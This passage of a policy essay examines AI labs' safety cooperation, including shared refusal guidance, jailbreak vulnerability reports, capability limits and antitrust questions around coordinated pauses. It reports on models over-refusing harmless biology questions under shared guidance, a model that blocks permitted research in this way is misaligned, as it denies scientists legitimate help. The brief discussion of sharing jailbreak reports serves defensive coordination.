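No documented case matches this one, and in some respects the biologist is better off than the television station whose report GIFCT members kept blocking. The station lost part of its audience, whereas she has lost assistance that she can still seek from a colleague or from a model made by a developer outside the Forum. Developers in several countries now publish documents on how their models should behave (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, 2026), so she at least has a general rule to challenge.

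Outsiders can also test whether models refuse too much. Anyone with access to the models can ask each one several hundred harmless biology questions and count the refusals, whereas nobody outside GIFCT can test its database. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. But such tests cannot explain why several models refuse the same thing. The companies may have used the same dataset, or their biologists may have separately reached the same view.

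The labs can fairly reply that members are free to ignore the Forum's guidance, and that a company with its own biologists is better able to do so than a small website is to review GIFCT's matches. This reply will be weaker if the Forum carries out its plan to distribute safety tools more widely, because smaller developers would be more likely to adopt the refusals without reviewing them.

### Which kinds of cooperation pass Douek's test?

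Douek would encourage companies to cooperate on harmful, well-defined material that small companies cannot find alone, and would leave disputed policy to each company. Vulnerability reports fit this standard well. A recipient can check a reported jailbreak by trying it, which makes errors easier to catch than in a database of hashes. A prompt that defeats one model often defeats others, and a small developer is unlikely to discover every attack by itself. Each company also keeps control of its own policy, because it decides what its model should refuse and uses the reports to enforce that decision.

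That last point has a limit, because a prompt counts as a jailbreak only if it gets around a rule, and the rule may be a bad one. Almost anyone would call a method for extracting nerve agent instructions a security flaw, but a method for getting a model to mock a head of state is a flaw only if the model should have refused. The Forum focuses on weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous autonomy, so most of its work doesn't raise such disputes.

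Refusal rules belong in the middle of the scale. The possible harm is extreme, which favours cooperation, and few of the questions involve political speech. But many involve ordinary science, and specialists can disagree about where help becomes dangerous. Douek wanted research before cooperation in such cases. Here that would mean measuring how often the shared guidance blocks legitimate work and letting outside biologists review a sample of it. If the Forum extended the guidance to election claims or hate speech, the guidance would move to the end of the scale where she wants companies to decide separately.

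### Who chooses the measure for a capability limit?

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November 2026, argues that developers should limit how superintelligent their models become relative to people. Its two principles are that the limits should evolve and that a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on educational technology, considered this a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits" (Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*). That is too dismissive, since a condition on progress is a kind of limit, but the principles as worded do not settle who would judge the safeguards.

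The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower figures being better. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) described it as a partial basis for the limits that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed earlier in November. To calculate it, a tester runs the model on a text and records the probability p that it gave to each word or word fragment that came next. The loss is the average of −ln p, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of about 2.08 gives a perplexity of 8, the same as if the model had given eight options equal probability each time.

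Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but says it has drawbacks as a limit. He argues that it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. This later stage of training teaches a model to solve problems and write code, and pretraining loss does not measure its effects. A company close to the limit could stop improving its pretraining, spend the money on reinforcement learning and release a much more capable model with the same loss.

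The choice of measure therefore determines which companies a limit slows down. A loss limit would be stricter for a company that relies on pretraining than for one whose strength is reinforcement learning. Each developer therefore has an interest in which measure is chosen. Outsiders would also struggle to check a loss figure, because calculating it requires the raw model from before the later training. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, who would monitor key figures with access similar to that of Anthropic's internal risk teams. These evaluators could check a loss figure, but somebody would still have to decide whether loss was the right thing to limit.

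A capability limit is not a content cartel under Douek's definition, because it removes neither content nor users. How capable AI should become is a disputed question of policy, so her scale would leave it to each company. Pachocki's proposal partly does this, since labs would adopt the common limits individually. But if one lab stops and the others continue, the others will still build the dangerous model, just as Islamic State's supporters moved from Telegram to Riot. The case for acting together is therefore very strong, but so is the case against letting the companies decide. The exchange has been more open than GIFCT was in its early years. Both companies published data that labs rarely share, and Kaplan publicly disagreed with a competitor's measure. But the people proposing and criticising the measure work for two of the companies it would restrain.

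## When does safety cooperation break antitrust law, and would an exemption make it more accountable?

Safety cooperation is most likely to break US antitrust law when competing AI developers agree to delay or stop work on their products. Sharing warnings about security flaws carries much less risk. An exemption would protect companies from lawsuits, but it would make them more accountable only if Congress attached conditions. A bill from July 2026 includes some conditions, but they would make companies answer mainly to the Justice Department, not to the public.

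### Why safety is a weak defence

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits any "conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal per se and condemn them without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output usually fall into this group. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products, as Felstead (2026), a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

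In the longer paper *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) notes that courts may decline to apply the per se rule when they have little experience of a type of arrangement, or when a product could not exist unless competitors agreed on something. Sports teams, for example, must agree on the size of the field. AI developers could plausibly argue that a safety pause is new to the courts. It would be harder to argue that their products depend on a pause, since they already sell models without one.

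Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A company can defend a restraint by showing that it helps competition, for instance by making a better product possible, but not by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, which is the most natural argument for a pause.

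Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who aren't customers. That may help, but AI isn't the only field that puts third parties at risk, since a bridge collapse can also kill people who never hired an engineer.

### Three ways to pause

The most developed proposal for a coordinated pause is Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's, published in 2023. Suppose Lab A's tests show that a new model gives usable help with a dangerous pathogen. Under the proposal, Lab A stops work on the model, and Labs B and C stop work on similar models when they learn of the result. Lab A investigates and adds safeguards, and all three labs resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on what Labs B and C have promised.

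If companies have promised nothing and pause training only because of public pressure, they face little antitrust risk, because section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. Courts have held that companies don't break the law merely by watching one another and acting alike, so the platforms that banned Alex Jones one after another probably faced little risk under section 1. But a voluntary pause is fragile. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month halt to training and collected tens of thousands of signatures, but no lab paused.

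In another version, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and tells the labs when to stop. Felstead considers this easier to defend, particularly if the tests are objective and leave the auditor no discretion. But one lab has still committed to stop when another's model fails, so the contracts together restrict what both companies produce.

A contract among the labs themselves is the riskiest version, but also the one most likely to hold, because a lab will stop only if it is confident that the others have stopped too. That confidence requires firm commitments, notice of failed tests, a way to verify compliance and consequences for cheating. Those terms would also give a plaintiff proof that an agreement existed and what it required. Douek's remedies would add to the evidence, since written rules and outside audits leave records.

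OpenAI's charter could raise the same problem. If a safety-conscious competitor comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Felstead points out that OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but would presumably need the competitor's consent to assist it. The two companies would then have an agreement, which could count as a restriction on output. The charter sets no precise trigger, so this may never happen.

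### Does legal uncertainty deter useful work?

Supporters of an exemption argue that companies avoid even lawful cooperation because they can't be sure what the law allows. A company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damage it caused, and state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue even if federal officials approve of the agreement.

In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors, including "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to harm competition. The agencies withdrew the guidelines as outdated in December 2024, over the dissent of Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). On 23 February 2026, they asked for comments on possible new guidance that would build on the old guidelines, according to the Mercatus Center's response. The Competitive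 Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group, welcomed the inquiry.

The most specific evidence that antitrust law deters safety cooperation comes from Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director. He testified that the law had forced members to take "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes this testimony and concludes that US companies are not working together to stop distillation.

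Meserole's testimony seems to conflict with Bloomberg's April report that three members were using the Forum to detect distillation. Both can be true if, when he testified, members had used the Forum to exchange information about how to recognise distillation but not to discuss what to do next, such as coordinating account closures. One company might describe a suspicious pattern of queries, for example, and leave each recipient to decide whether to close an account. Members could share much more. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested pooling network origins, signs of suspicious accounts and hashed prompts, which would bring GIFCT's basic technique to AI.

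Much of the other evidence comes from companies, their employees and lawyers who want the law changed. Just Security acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. The Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement only three months after the agencies withdrew the guidelines, so the uncertainty did not stop them from sharing warnings. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. Felstead suggests that they may have left out unreleased models for fear of regulators, though commercial secrecy would explain it equally well. The argument that antitrust law deters cooperation is stronger for joint action, such as delaying releases, than for exchanging information.

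### The September 2026 statements and the lawsuit

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for "industry-wide coordination" to limit the rate of AI progress. He wanted the US government to mediate, or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, who replied "Dario is right", Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the proposal that day.

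Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start work. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act. They want triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement, and they hope to represent other subscribers across the country.

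The plaintiffs argue that the price stayed the same while the product became worse than it would have been under competition, whereas most antitrust plaintiffs complain of higher prices. If an agreement delays a better model from March to June, a subscriber who pays $20 a month gets a worse product for three months at the same price. The alleged agreement resembles the macaroni makers' agreement to use less semolina, and model quality is easier to measure than the quality of content moderation. But the plaintiffs concede that the alleged agreement is too recent to have affected any released product, as Levine (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*.

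Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies entirely on press reports and executives' public statements, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision not to wait as evidence of intent. They also point to a July statement in which executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, and to a working group that the plaintiffs say had met regularly since then.

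The replies are weak evidence of a binding deal, because endorsing an essay does not commit a company to slowing down, and the quoted posts set no speed limit, date or penalty. Lehane's statement is better evidence that the companies were in contact, but it does not show what they agreed to. The case against SpaceXAI looks weakest, since Levine attributes only Musk's post to it.

The plaintiffs do not allege that the companies' fears about AI are fake, and they have little need to. Under *Professional Engineers*, a sincere belief that competition is dangerous is a poor defence. But their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, sounded closer to Douek than to an ordinary antitrust lawyer when he warned of catastrophe if "private self-serving agreements" between technology companies control AI safety.

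By 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four companies, and none had responded. Their responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the first case conference is scheduled for 23 December. The court has not certified a class or ruled on the allegations.

The suit could reduce accountability, because the plaintiffs built their case from public remarks and cautious lawyers may now advise executives to explain less. But it could also increase accountability if the court lets the case proceed, because the plaintiffs could then use the court's powers to obtain internal records, which no outsider can demand from the Frontier Model Forum.

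### What the July 2026 bill would allow

Two senators and two representatives, one from each party in each chamber, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July 2026. They followed a precedent from cybersecurity. In 2014 the antitrust agencies announced that their rules should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats, and the next year Congress wrote an exemption into law. The new bill would protect sharing information, giving assistance and coordinating delays in developing or releasing AI, if the purpose is to address one of six risks:

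- theft or weaponisation of AI, including distillation, by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, where it seriously threatens national security
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- certain serious risks to critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee AI or switch it off
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of the risks above
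- vulnerability to unauthorised access that creates one of those risks or that one of the four countries directs

A company that wanted this protection would have to prove in court that it had acted in good faith and exclusively to address a covered risk. That could be difficult for efforts to stop distillation, which also protect the company's revenue, and for a general slowdown, if the company also wanted to save money or give workers more time to adapt.

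Companies would need internal controls on using shared information for other purposes. They would have to notify the Justice Department before coordinating a delay. The department could ask a court to stop conduct that violated antitrust law. A court could also stop good-faith cooperation that was reasonably likely to make the covered risks worse.

These powers are stronger than any GIFCT's advisory committee ever had, and they address some of Douek's concerns. The list of risks and the internal controls would make it harder for cooperation to spread to new purposes. Smaller developers would get the same legal protection as members of the Frontier Model Forum, although the bill would not give them a say in what the large companies decide.

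Just Security's description of the bill does not mention other remedies that Douek wanted, including a right for independent experts or civil society groups to demand information, human rights audits, and published figures that an auditor could check. It also doesn't mention an appeal for someone who loses an account because of a shared warning. The duty to notify applies to delays, so companies could exchange information about users without telling the department.

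People at the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors and supports the bill, argue in Just Security that its safeguards make abuse "highly unlikely". By abuse, they mean using the exemption to weaken competition. Douek is also concerned about honest mistakes. If several companies shared a badly drawn list of dangerous questions in good faith, they might satisfy every condition in the bill, and a scientist whose work they blocked would have no new way to challenge the decision.

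### The case against an exemption

The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", meaning building an advantage that keeps competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The charge is less convincing if only the leading labs slow down, because competitors could then catch up. It is more convincing if the leaders also persuade the government to impose their limits on everyone, or if they save money by slowing down and still keep their customers.

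Critics of corporate power also object to an exemption. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Zephyr Teachout complains that AI companies say their products could cause mass destruction and then ask for their own regulator, the removal of state laws, and immunity from laws against collusion. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes a different structure for safety talks until Washington provides better leadership.

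Some lawyers think antitrust law already leaves the companies enough room to cooperate on safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, of the law firm V&E, argues that the law offers several routes with different degrees of protection and oversight. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance, though this often takes months. A federal statute also guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it limits damages. The statute excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not cover a pause unless Congress changed it.

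In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reported that most of a panel of antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption but saw value in agency guidance. One warned of a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another doubted that agencies should weigh safety against competition at all. This expert said that *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids it, and that officials could then excuse other restraints on competition by citing whatever social goal was in fashion.

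Guidance is easier to correct than a statute, but it would not have prevented *Buist*, because it describes how federal enforcers are likely to act and does not bind private plaintiffs or states. Companies that want certainty therefore have a reason to prefer legislation, while their critics have a reason to keep private lawsuits available.

### Harm to competition and lack of oversight

An agreement between companies can comply with antitrust law without satisfying Douek's concern, or satisfy her concern and still be illegal. An antitrust court decides whether the agreement harms competition, while Douek wants to know whether anyone outside the companies can check what they decide together.

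The shared guidance on which biology questions a model should refuse could well survive an antitrust case. The companies would still compete on price and on nearly everything their models can do, so a court might find little harm to the market. But the guidance would fail Douek's test because it is confidential.

Suppose the labs agree to give government evaluators 90 days with every new model before release. A recent executive order asks for only 30 days, and compliance is voluntary. Just Security argues that companies might want to offer more time but fear falling behind competitors if they do it alone. A joint promise could be illegal because it would delay everyone's products, even though it would give outsiders a better chance to find problems. Douek would still want independent experts involved, since she worries about governments gaining power through companies' cooperation.

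An exemption removes the antitrust test without itself providing the oversight Douek wants. In a Department of Justice transcript, a former member of the Antitrust Modernization Commission, which reported in 2007, recalls its conclusion that under an exemption "competition is replaced by government regulation". If Congress granted the exemption without the regulation, neither competition nor a regulator would protect users.

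Congress could instead require developers to stop when their models reach specified levels of capability. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. Legislators would also have to set the limits in public. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.
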